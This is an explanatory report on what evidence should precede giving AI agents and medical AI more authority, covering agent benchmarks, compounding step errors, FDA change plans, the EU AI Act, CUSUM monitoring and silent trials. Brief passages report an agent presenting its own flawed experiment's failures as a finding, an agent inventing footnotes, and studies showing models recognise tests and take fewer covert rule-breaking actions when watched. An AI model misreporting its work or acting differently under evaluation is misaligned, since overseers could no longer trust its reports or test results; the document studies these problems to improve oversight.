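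The 17-point gap does not make Fable 5.2 the better choice for every employer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's previous round, in October, had only 11 tasks, so replacing a few of them could change the average. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although that model did poorly at software engineering. An employer therefore needs to validate a model locally on its own tasks, just as a hospital does on its own patients.

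None of the six models in the November round met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. A score of 65% or even 82% does not mean the model can do that share of the work unsupervised. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task in the October round would have needed revision if a person had submitted it. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, and a manager who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it.

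Grading whole projects as acceptable or not gives a much lower score than counting the requirements met. The Remote Labor Index grades 240 real freelance projects this way, including architectural drawings and videos. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The two results were eight months apart, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so relying on an old test result can also make a company too cautious.

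Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that small task from its test and now partly automates it. This is a sensible task to automate first, because a colleague can quickly see whether most charts are usable.

### Success rates that depend on the task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users to 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model).

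For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the average rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have learned which work to delegate, and that alone can raise an average considerably. In an invented example, monitoring makes up 10% of tasks in spring and 40% in autumn, and coding makes up the rest:

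- Spring: 0.10 × 79% + 0.90 × 25% = 30%
- Autumn: 0.40 × 79% + 0.60 × 25% = 47%

The agents in this example have not improved at either task. OpenAI's agents probably did improve, but the average cannot show by how much. The average is also a poor basis for giving agents more authority, because 46% understates their reliability on monitoring and overstates it on code for serving models.

A higher success rate does not always justify more authority. Engineers can test new code before using it, so failures there often waste only time. If an agent overlooks a fault in a training run, people may not notice until the run has wasted days of computing. OpenAI would need to know how many of the 21% of failures in monitoring were of this kind. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy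 a system.

### From one correct answer to twenty correct steps

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail on the next attempt. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 test questions right, and gets each of the other ten right four times out of five. Its accuracy on a single run averages 98%, so one run would show about two errors, even though the model can fail on ten questions.

However, new scenarios can expose failures that repeated runs of the same ones may miss. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30, the simulated patient chose the right course of action either every time or never, so more runs of the same scenarios would have revealed little.

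Small error rates add up when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With a 95% success rate and 20 steps, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%:

| Success per step | All 20 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

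A small improvement on a benchmark of single steps, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that an agent completes.

Steps in real tasks are rarely independent, so the true completion rate can be higher or lower than 36%. If an agent performs every step correctly in 95 of 100 tasks and fails every step in the other five, it averages 95% per step and completes 95% of its tasks. If every 20-step task instead contains exactly one step that the agent cannot do, it still averages 95% per step but completes no tasks.

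The second pattern occurs in practice. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI asked an agent to copy an article into the group's newsletter. It copied the main text but invented the footnotes. Such an agent will spoil every article that has footnotes, however well it does everything else. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers, while the researcher watched in case he had to step in.

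The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the task. If an agent with a 5% error rate per step notices and repairs four of every five errors, its effective error rate falls to 1%, and its success rate over 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 82%. An unnoticed error, however, can spread. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical papers in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

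A developer therefore can't calculate an agent's reliability from its accuracy on single steps. The developer has to run each whole task several times and record where the agent fails. If the failures cluster at one recognisable step, a person can approve that step and leave the others to the agent, but this doesn't work if the failures are scattered across many steps.

### Test recognition and frequent replacement

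Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. A good test result may therefore reflect only how a model behaves during tests. Testers can reduce the problem by using tasks taken from real work, but they also need to check behaviour after release.

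Those checks have little time to accumulate before the next model arrives. In Epoch AI's October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. About a month later, the group tested their successors, and Fable 5.2 scored 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, only Fable improved on this work, by 17 points, and a customer could not have predicted that from the version numbers.

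New models are also becoming harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes this problem for skills relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Tests that the best models nearly always pass can't distinguish between them, and realistic projects take experts a long time to grade.

Even a better model can introduce new errors. Suppose a company keeps 500 past tasks with known answers. The old model gets 475 right and the new one 480, but the new one fixes 15 old errors and fails ten tasks that the old model got right. Staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong will not be looking for those ten errors. The company therefore needs to compare the two models task by task, as well as by total score. It can do this in shadow mode, with the old model still in use, if the supplier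 keeps that model available.

Rare failures are much harder to rule out between releases. A company needs 3,000 independent tasks without a serious failure to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below one in 1,000. If it can check 1,000 tasks a month, that takes three months, and the supplier may have released another model by then. Makers of medical devices can agree some planned updates with a regulator in advance, but a new general-purpose model may behave differently on every task. As with Waymo's software releases, the company cannot simply count the old model's results towards the 3,000, though they help it choose what to test.

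## Rules for approved systems: intended use, updates and monitoring

A company can sell a language model without saying what it is for, but medical device law requires a stated use and ties the software's authority to it. Regulators then have to decide how much the software can change before the evidence for that use no longer applies.

### Authority tied to a stated use

In the United States, a device's intended use is the purpose its maker has for it, as shown by its label, advertising and other claims. The FDA assesses whether the evidence supports that use. Its authorisation of IDx-DR, for example, covers one disease in adults who have not already been diagnosed with it and whose eyes are photographed with one model of camera.

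A system's intended use includes its level of automation. A program sold to help a doctor diagnose a skin lesion has a different intended use from one that makes the diagnosis alone, even if the code is identical. Evidence for the program that helps a doctor does not automatically support the one that works alone, because the doctor was there to catch mistakes.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar concept called the intended purpose. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, states this purpose and the conditions of use in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes that description more important. AI built into a product now has a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that stops a machine when a hand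 comes near has such a function, but software that only makes the machine faster does not. This spares harmless features from strict rules, but it also gives companies a reason to understate their products' role in safety.

### When a hospital goes beyond the stated use

Stating a system's intended use does not physically prevent other uses. A Waymo car can check its position against a map, but a program that receives only photographs cannot check the patient's age.

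American law generally lets doctors use a lawfully sold device for a purpose the FDA has not authorised, because the agency regulates companies, not medical practice. The device's maker is not allowed to promote that use. If a patient is harmed and sues, a court will usually ask whether the doctor and the hospital took reasonable care. The FDA's authorisation would be weak evidence that they did, since the agency never assessed the device for that use. The maker may also be liable, for instance if it encouraged the use.

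In Europe, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system has to follow the provider's instructions. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an organisation can also become the provider itself if it puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use. For example, a hospital that used a general chat assistant to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would be repurposing it for a use that the Act lists as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital would have to produce the testing and documentation that the Act requires of a provider. These are duties towards regulators, and other laws determine who compensates an injured patient.

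### Updates agreed in advance

An authorised device may also change while its intended use stays the same. The maker must normally apply to the FDA again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protects patients from untested software but can delay improvements.

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Using a plan is optional, and the advice, unlike the law behind it, is not binding.

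The plan begins with a description of each change. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If the software adapts to each hospital, the maker also has to describe the local conditions that would justify a difference.

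Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers four matters:

- where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the people developing the model;
- what will trigger retraining, and which parts of the model may change;
- which measurements the new version must pass, with the pass marks set in advance;
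- how the update will reach users, and how the maker will monitor it afterwards.

FDA's suggested questions include how a maker will avoid bias if it uses the same test cases repeatedly. A developer who tries 20 versions on one test set and keeps the best, for example, has partly selected for luck. FDA also suggests asking whether the maker has criteria for going back to the previous version.

The final part is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the assessment compares the unmodified device with versions that each contain one change, and also considers all the changes together, since updates that are safe separately can interfere with one another. For example, a new image filter might improve the pictures but raise the scores of a model retrained on unfiltered ones.

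### How a plan works in practice

The FDA illustrates its advice with hypothetical devices, including intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. The maker collects the data, retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the maker updates the label, tells users and releases the new version without a new application.

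Comparing each update with the original device keeps small losses from adding up beyond the permitted margin. Suppose the original detects 90% of cases and the margin is two percentage points. If each update only had to come within two points of the one before, five updates could lower sensitivity to 80% without failing a test. If each update is compared with the original instead, none may fall below 88%.

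In a second version of the example, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan didn't include that claim or a method for testing it. The maker therefore has to apply again, even though the software seems to have improved.

Under an authorised plan, the maker runs the tests, judges whether the new version has passed and keeps the records. The FDA does not intend to review changes made under the plan again, even when the maker later submits another application. This resembles Waymo's review of its own software releases, except that a regulator has approved the pass marks beforehand. A maker that departs from its plan can face legal action, including seizure of the product.

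Hospitals also need to know about these updates. The FDA recommends that the label mention the plan and that makers describe each change and the device's current performance. Without this information, a hospital that has chosen its own alert threshold would have no warning that the scores might shift. Scores did shift in Scotland when an update to mammography machines changed the images.

### Changes that need a new application

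If the plan does not describe a proposed change, or the new version has not passed the agreed tests using the agreed methods, the maker has to check whether the ordinary rules require an application. They usually do for significant changes.

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients | Yes |
| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Often |
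| Better performance in a subgroup already within the authorised population | Often |
| A new claim, such as predicting a condition before it starts | Usually not |
| A new intended use | No |
| Different tests or pass marks | No, because changing the plan generally needs an application |

The approach in the second row might have suited AEYE Health, which ran new patient studies before adding a handheld camera to its eye-screening system. With a plan, the company would still have needed the studies, but it could have agreed on their design and pass marks with the FDA at the outset.

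The fifth row matters most for automation authority. Letting advisory software act without a doctor would almost certainly change its intended use. A plan therefore allows an authorised system to become more accurate, but not to gain more authority because of that accuracy. FDA also considers most changes to the stated patients or conditions too difficult to assess in advance.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

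Most AI medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Laboratory tests or tests on stored images can be enough to show this, without a clinical trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, in 182 recall events. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through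 clinical trials.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 devices, found more recalls among devices with no information on supporting clinical studies. Devices with problems of incorrect use were recalled at an estimated 3.3 times the rate of others. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 10.7, but it suggests that makers should test how people use a device as well as how accurate it is.

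The two studies examined overlapping groups of devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither can show that a trial would have prevented a given recall, because makers may run trials mainly for certain kinds of product, and a widely used device gives people more opportunities to notice a fault. The 43% figure also overstates how common early recalls will prove to be, because a device authorised in 2023 has not had time to be recalled in its fifth year. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

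Even so, if a measurement error appears within months, a study in ordinary clinics has a good chance of finding it first. A low recall rate is weaker evidence of safety, because a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

### What a hospital can monitor

A hospital can chart three things once a system is in use. They differ in how soon they show a change and in what they miss:

| Chart | Example | Available | What it can miss |
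|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, scanner models, missing blood results | The same day | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged, average score | The same day | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Outcomes | Confirmed disease, missed cases | Days to years later | Patients whose outcome nobody learns |

A chart of outputs would have shown the effect of the Scottish scanner update at once, because the share of women flagged roughly tripled. But only a chart of outcomes would have revealed the Covid-19 model's overestimate of deaths after vaccination.

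### An alarm that adds up small changes

Errors vary from week to week by chance, so staff need a rule for deciding when a rise is real. A simple rule raises an alarm after one very bad week. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, instead adds up smaller excesses over several weeks:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in week t, and k is a reference value between the usual number and the number that would cause concern. Each week, the running total S changes by xₜ − k but never goes below zero, so a long good period cannot hide later problems.

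In an invented example, a hospital rechecks 100 decisions a week and normally finds five errors. It wants to know quickly if the number rises to nine, so it sets k at seven and raises an alarm when S reaches six:

| Week | Errors | Errors minus 7 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

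No single week looks alarming. A common limit for a single week is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 12 errors, and the worst week had 10.

A lower limit catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. If each of the 100 decisions is independent, the rules perform as follows on average:

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise from 5% to 9% |
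|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, alarm at 3 | 29 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm at 6 | 4.4 years | 3.6 weeks |
| One week with 12 or more errors | 4.5 years | 5.3 weeks |

The last two rules produce similarly few false alarms, but the CUSUM detects the problem more than a week sooner. The best limit depends on what staff do after an alarm. Two false alarms a year do little harm if staff only recheck another 100 cases, but they do more if staff switch the system off and patients wait longer for results. A system that acts alone should have a lower limit than one that advises, because more of its errors reach patients before the alarm goes off.

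### Late and missing outcomes

These detection times assume that the hospital learns about errors in the week they happen. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a week, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 9% adds 40 errors a week. About 140 extra errors occur before the CUSUM raises an alarm if outcomes are known immediately, and about 460 if they take eight weeks to arrive. Interval cancers in breast screening can take two years to appear, so a chart that tracks them is useful for judging a programme but far too slow to protect women from a faulty update.

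Missing outcomes also bias the chart, because flagged patients usually have more tests than cleared patients. The chart therefore counts false alarms well but undercounts missed disease. A system that begins to miss more cases can then appear to improve because it raises fewer false alarms. Rechecking a random sample of cleared patients reduces this bias.

The sample an auditor checks also has to match the current mix of patients, as Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) warn in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. In a simplified version of their example, a system errs in 5% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men, so the overall error rate is 6.5%. If the mix reverses, the rate rises to 18.5%, but an auditor who keeps checking 90 men and ten women will still report 6.5%.

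### A shift that accuracy figures missed

Kore and colleagues tested whether a hospital could detect a change without knowing any outcomes. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for identifying 14 findings. Covid-19 caused a real shift during that period, as lungs with unusual cloudy patches became common and people with other illnesses stayed away.

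The researchers reduced each X-ray to a list of 512 numbers that summarise the picture, and added the model's 14 outputs. They compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one and used a statistical test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. A result below 5% counted as a shift.

The model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed during the first wave, so a hospital that tracked only that average would have had no sign that its patients had changed. The combined test of images and outputs detected the change, though with a delay.

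The alarm does not mean the model had become dangerous. The stable AUC may be correct, because a model can keep ranking the old findings well in new patients. But Covid-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the average AUC did not measure how well the model handled it. The reference labels were also extracted from radiologists' reports by software whose accuracy may have changed. An alarm of this kind is therefore a reason to have experts check a sample of recent cases. A shift can be detectable without being harmful, a distinction reflected in the title of a later paper on chest X-rays, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026).

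The test was also more sensitive to some shifts than others. When Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts using 4,000 images per sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before it detected the change. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. It could test smaller samples more often, but with a 5% cut-off, about one test in 20 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

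Scores for individual findings were more sensitive than the average over all 14, but also noisier. A hospital could run a CUSUM chart for each of the few findings that would be most dangerous to miss, though every added chart brings its own false alarms.

### The rules in late 2026

The FDA has no general rule requiring that every AI device's accuracy be measured continuously in use. If a device has a change plan, the agency asks whether the maker will monitor real-world performance beyond the ordinary requirements and, if not, why this is unnecessary. In January 2025 it issued a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on managing AI devices throughout their life. That September it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Guidance and consultations can improve practice, but they don't oblige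 hospitals to collect the outcomes needed for monitoring.

As written, the EU's AI Act requires more. A high-risk system must stay accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life, and its instructions must state its accuracy. Providers must collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too, and if they find a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

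Those duties do not apply yet. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

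Until August 2028, medical device law alone will govern software such as ChestLink, which already writes X-ray reports without a radiologist. That law requires makers to monitor their products after sale, but lawmakers did not design it for retrained models.

One reason for the delay is that the Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. Technical standards are supposed to spell out such requirements, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

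The duties for medical devices may also change again before they apply. The amending regulation lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. This could weaken monitoring if the Commission judges equivalence too loosely. A general duty to monitor a product after sale is not equivalent to measuring an AI system's accuracy, because a hospital can record every complaint and still not know how many patients the software wrongly cleared.

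## Which evidence should come before more authority

Monitoring limits the harm from a bad decision about authority, but an organisation still has to decide what to test before it lets a system act with less review. It can draw on seven kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on the developer's own data | A model that has memorised its training cases | Any new site, period or equipment | Days, if the correct answers are on file |
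| External validation | Effects of other patients, scanners and record-keeping | Untested sites and later changes | At least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome at each site |
| Local validation | Effects of the site's own patients and equipment | Faults in live data and later changes | The same number, all from one site |
| Shadow mode | Faults in live data, and changes since the old records | How staff and patients respond | Five months and 150 patients in one hospital's trial |
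| Prospective trial with human review | How staff use the output | Errors that matter only once the reviewer has gone | 15 months and 7,651 patients in the Thai eye-screening study |
| Randomised trial on outcomes | Whether people do better or worse | Other sites and later software versions | Almost five years and 105,934 women in MASAI |
| Monitored rollout | How the system performs without prior approval | Harms too rare or too slow for the monitoring | Continuous, with some risk to the public |

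The order is only approximate. A small, well-monitored rollout of software acting alone provides more evidence about that use than a randomised trial of the same software advising doctors. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, warns against treating a prospective study as proof of benefit when the system merely ran alongside ordinary care.

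The case numbers for external validation are a rule of thumb from Van Calster and colleagues, who also show why one external site is not enough. Researchers tested a model for predicting Covid-19 deaths in hospital on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new group of 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied much more. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, and at a new site it could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model would predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, and at the high end only about half as many. Even after 24 tests, a 25th hospital would have to check the model on its own patients to know whether it predicted too many deaths or too few.

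### Shadow mode: a model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that ran a model in shadow mode, with its answers hidden from the doctors treating the patients. The test exposed a complete failure of the model.

Some babies have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. Some of these babies need surgery and others recover without it, so doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and sometimes order painful tests that involve radiation. The hospital's model estimated from one scan whether a kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. It correctly identified 92% of the obstructed kidneys and 69% of the others.

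From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 kidney scans from 150 children, while doctors treated them as usual. The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

The researchers suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, the balance of left and right kidneys was different, and the images looked different. Adding each child's age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which compress a picture, and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUC to 0.85. The random split of the original data could not have exposed this fault because both parts contained only JPEGs.

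The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so that trial no longer counted as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, and the model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys and cleared 54% of the others. By these figures, about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed.

Kwong and colleagues also checked subgroups and found a sensitivity above 90% in each one that had any cases. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but their scans included only six obstructed kidneys. Even if those six were independent, the true miss rate for girls could be as high as 39%.

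A silent trial's results also depend on how researchers establish the correct answer. In this trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child later had surgery, so the model was partly predicting surgeons' habits and parents' wishes. Because nobody acted on the model's answers, the trial could not show whether using it would have led to fewer tests for children. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories, where silent use can measure accuracy and speed but cannot establish that pathologists save time.

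Hospitals run these trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the system's outputs against what clinicians at the site found to be true. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write them, wants the trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

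### Predicting performance without correct answers

Even in shadow mode, someone has to establish the correct answer for each case, which can take months. It would take much less work to predict a system's performance at a new site from unlabelled cases, whose correct answers nobody knows yet.

One method, reweighting, adjusts the old test results to the new site's mix of cases:

R̂(new) = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

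A test case counts for more if cases like it are more common at the new site than in the test. In the earlier example, the system is right in 97% of cases in a large group and 77% in a small one that makes up a tenth of the test. In a town where the groups are equal in size, each case from the large group gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each case from the small group gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted prediction is 87%, which is correct but less precise. If the test had 1,000 cases, 100 of them now supply half of the estimate, which becomes about as uncertain as one based on 360 cases. Weighting cannot make up for a group that was absent from the test.

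This calculation is valid under covariate shift, when P(y|x) is the same in both places. If the base rate P(y) has changed but P(x|y) has not, the correct weight is P_new(y) / P_old(y). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can work for every kind of shift. Without an assumption about what changed, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine the error rate.

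An invented example shows why. At the old hospital 10% of patients have a disease, the system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and it flags 18% of patients. At the new hospital it flags 34%. At least three explanations fit, with these results per 1,000 patients:

| Explanation | Patients with the disease | False alarms | Missed cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and unflagged patients are as likely to be ill as before | 178 | 170 | 8 | 18% |
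| More patients are ill, but sensitivity and specificity are unchanged | 300 | 70 | 30 | 10% |
| New scanner software raises healthy patients' scores | 100 | 250 | 10 | 26% |

The system flags 340 patients in every row, so counting flags for longer would not distinguish between the rows. Diagnosing 50 of the flagged patients probably would, because about half would be ill in the first row, four fifths in the second and a quarter in the third.

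### The Ben-David bound

Learning theory puts a limit on the error at a new site, but one part of that limit is unknown for the same reason. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any rule h from the class that a learning method can choose from,

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. The divergence, d, measures how much the inputs differ. Formally, it is twice the largest difference between the two places in how often two rules from the class disagree. Researchers can approximate it from unlabelled cases by training a program to tell the two places' inputs apart. The last term, λ, is the combined error, at the old and new places, of the single rule that does best on both. Nobody can calculate it without correct answers from the new place.

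If the old error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the new error is at most 17%. If λ is instead 40%, because no single rule works well in both places, the limit is 55%. A hospital cannot tell these situations apart by measuring d. For the model that overestimated Covid-19 deaths once most people had the vaccine, d could be close to zero and λ could account for all of the change.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. In the 2018 pneumonia study, a network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. For networks of that kind, ½d is close to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%, which is far worse than the pneumonia model actually performed at other hospitals.

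### Recent tests of prediction methods

Other methods use the system's own confidence in its answers. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it at the old site equals the system's accuracy there. They then estimate the system's accuracy at the new site as the share of cases there above the same threshold. On standard image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

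Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, refined this approach by adjusting confidence separately for each possible diagnosis. Across 197 shifts in three image classification tasks, their estimates were wrong on average by about three percentage points for accuracy, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for positive predictive value. A hospital deciding whether to remove a reviewer mainly needs the last two, because when a disease is rare a system can miss most cases and still have high accuracy. Li and colleagues say no method can guarantee its estimates under every shift, and they recommend checking a small labelled sample if the shift may be severe.

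Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how reweighting can mislead. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. In one test, they increased the share of inactive customers. In another, they simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half of the customers, whatever those customers had really done. They then estimated the model's F1 score without using the new customers' outcomes. The table gives the average error of the estimate:

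| What changed | Reweighting | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Reweighting was almost exact when the customers had changed, but worse than doing nothing when the database was faulty. Faults in the data supply should be recorded as they happen, because the shifted data alone do not show which kind of change occurred.

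Ranking several models is easier than estimating the error of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without using any diagnoses. The best ranking had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the models' true performance, which means that only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which models to test first, but the best of the six might still be unsafe.

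### Local validation and small hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues are right that no finite set of studies proves a model will work at the next hospital. The strongest objection is that doctors could not meet this standard either. In one study they cite, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52, yet hospitals still let radiologists work. But radiologists make partly different mistakes, while one program can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend measuring how much performance varies between sites, testing locally before use and monitoring afterwards, rather than demanding certainty. Their argument is therefore more a reason not to give a model permanent permission than a reason to refuse permission altogether.

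Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that a model for predicting hospital readmissions should arouse suspicion if it works equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients, care and record-keeping differ so much between them. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it without letting its predictions affect care, adjust it using the new data and keep retesting it.

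Small hospitals may not have enough cases to measure a model's reliability precisely. *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage* describes a model that predicts which patients will need a chest drain after a lung biopsy. At a second hospital its AUC was 0.683, but only 34 patients needed a drain, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.579 to 0.779. The model might be little better than guessing there, or almost as good as at the first hospital, where the AUC was 0.786. If 1% of patients have a disease, a clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year would need five years to find 100 cases.

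Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data help adapt a model. A small sample can also expose a serious fault. The Toronto model should have flagged about half of the kidneys in the first silent trial. Had it been working properly, it would have had a less than one in 1,000 chance of flagging ten unrelated children in a row. But a sample of ten children, or even 100, is too small to show whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%.

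A small clinic can pool its results with those of similar clinics, which again is a form of external validation, or it can keep human review. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends matching the evidence to how widely a hospital or company will use the model and what harm its errors could cause. A model for one hospital mainly needs local tests, followed by a silent trial if it will influence care, while a model for many hospitals also needs external validation. This approach is more workable than replacing one kind of test with the other, because buyers need to know how much a product's performance varies between sites before they choose it.

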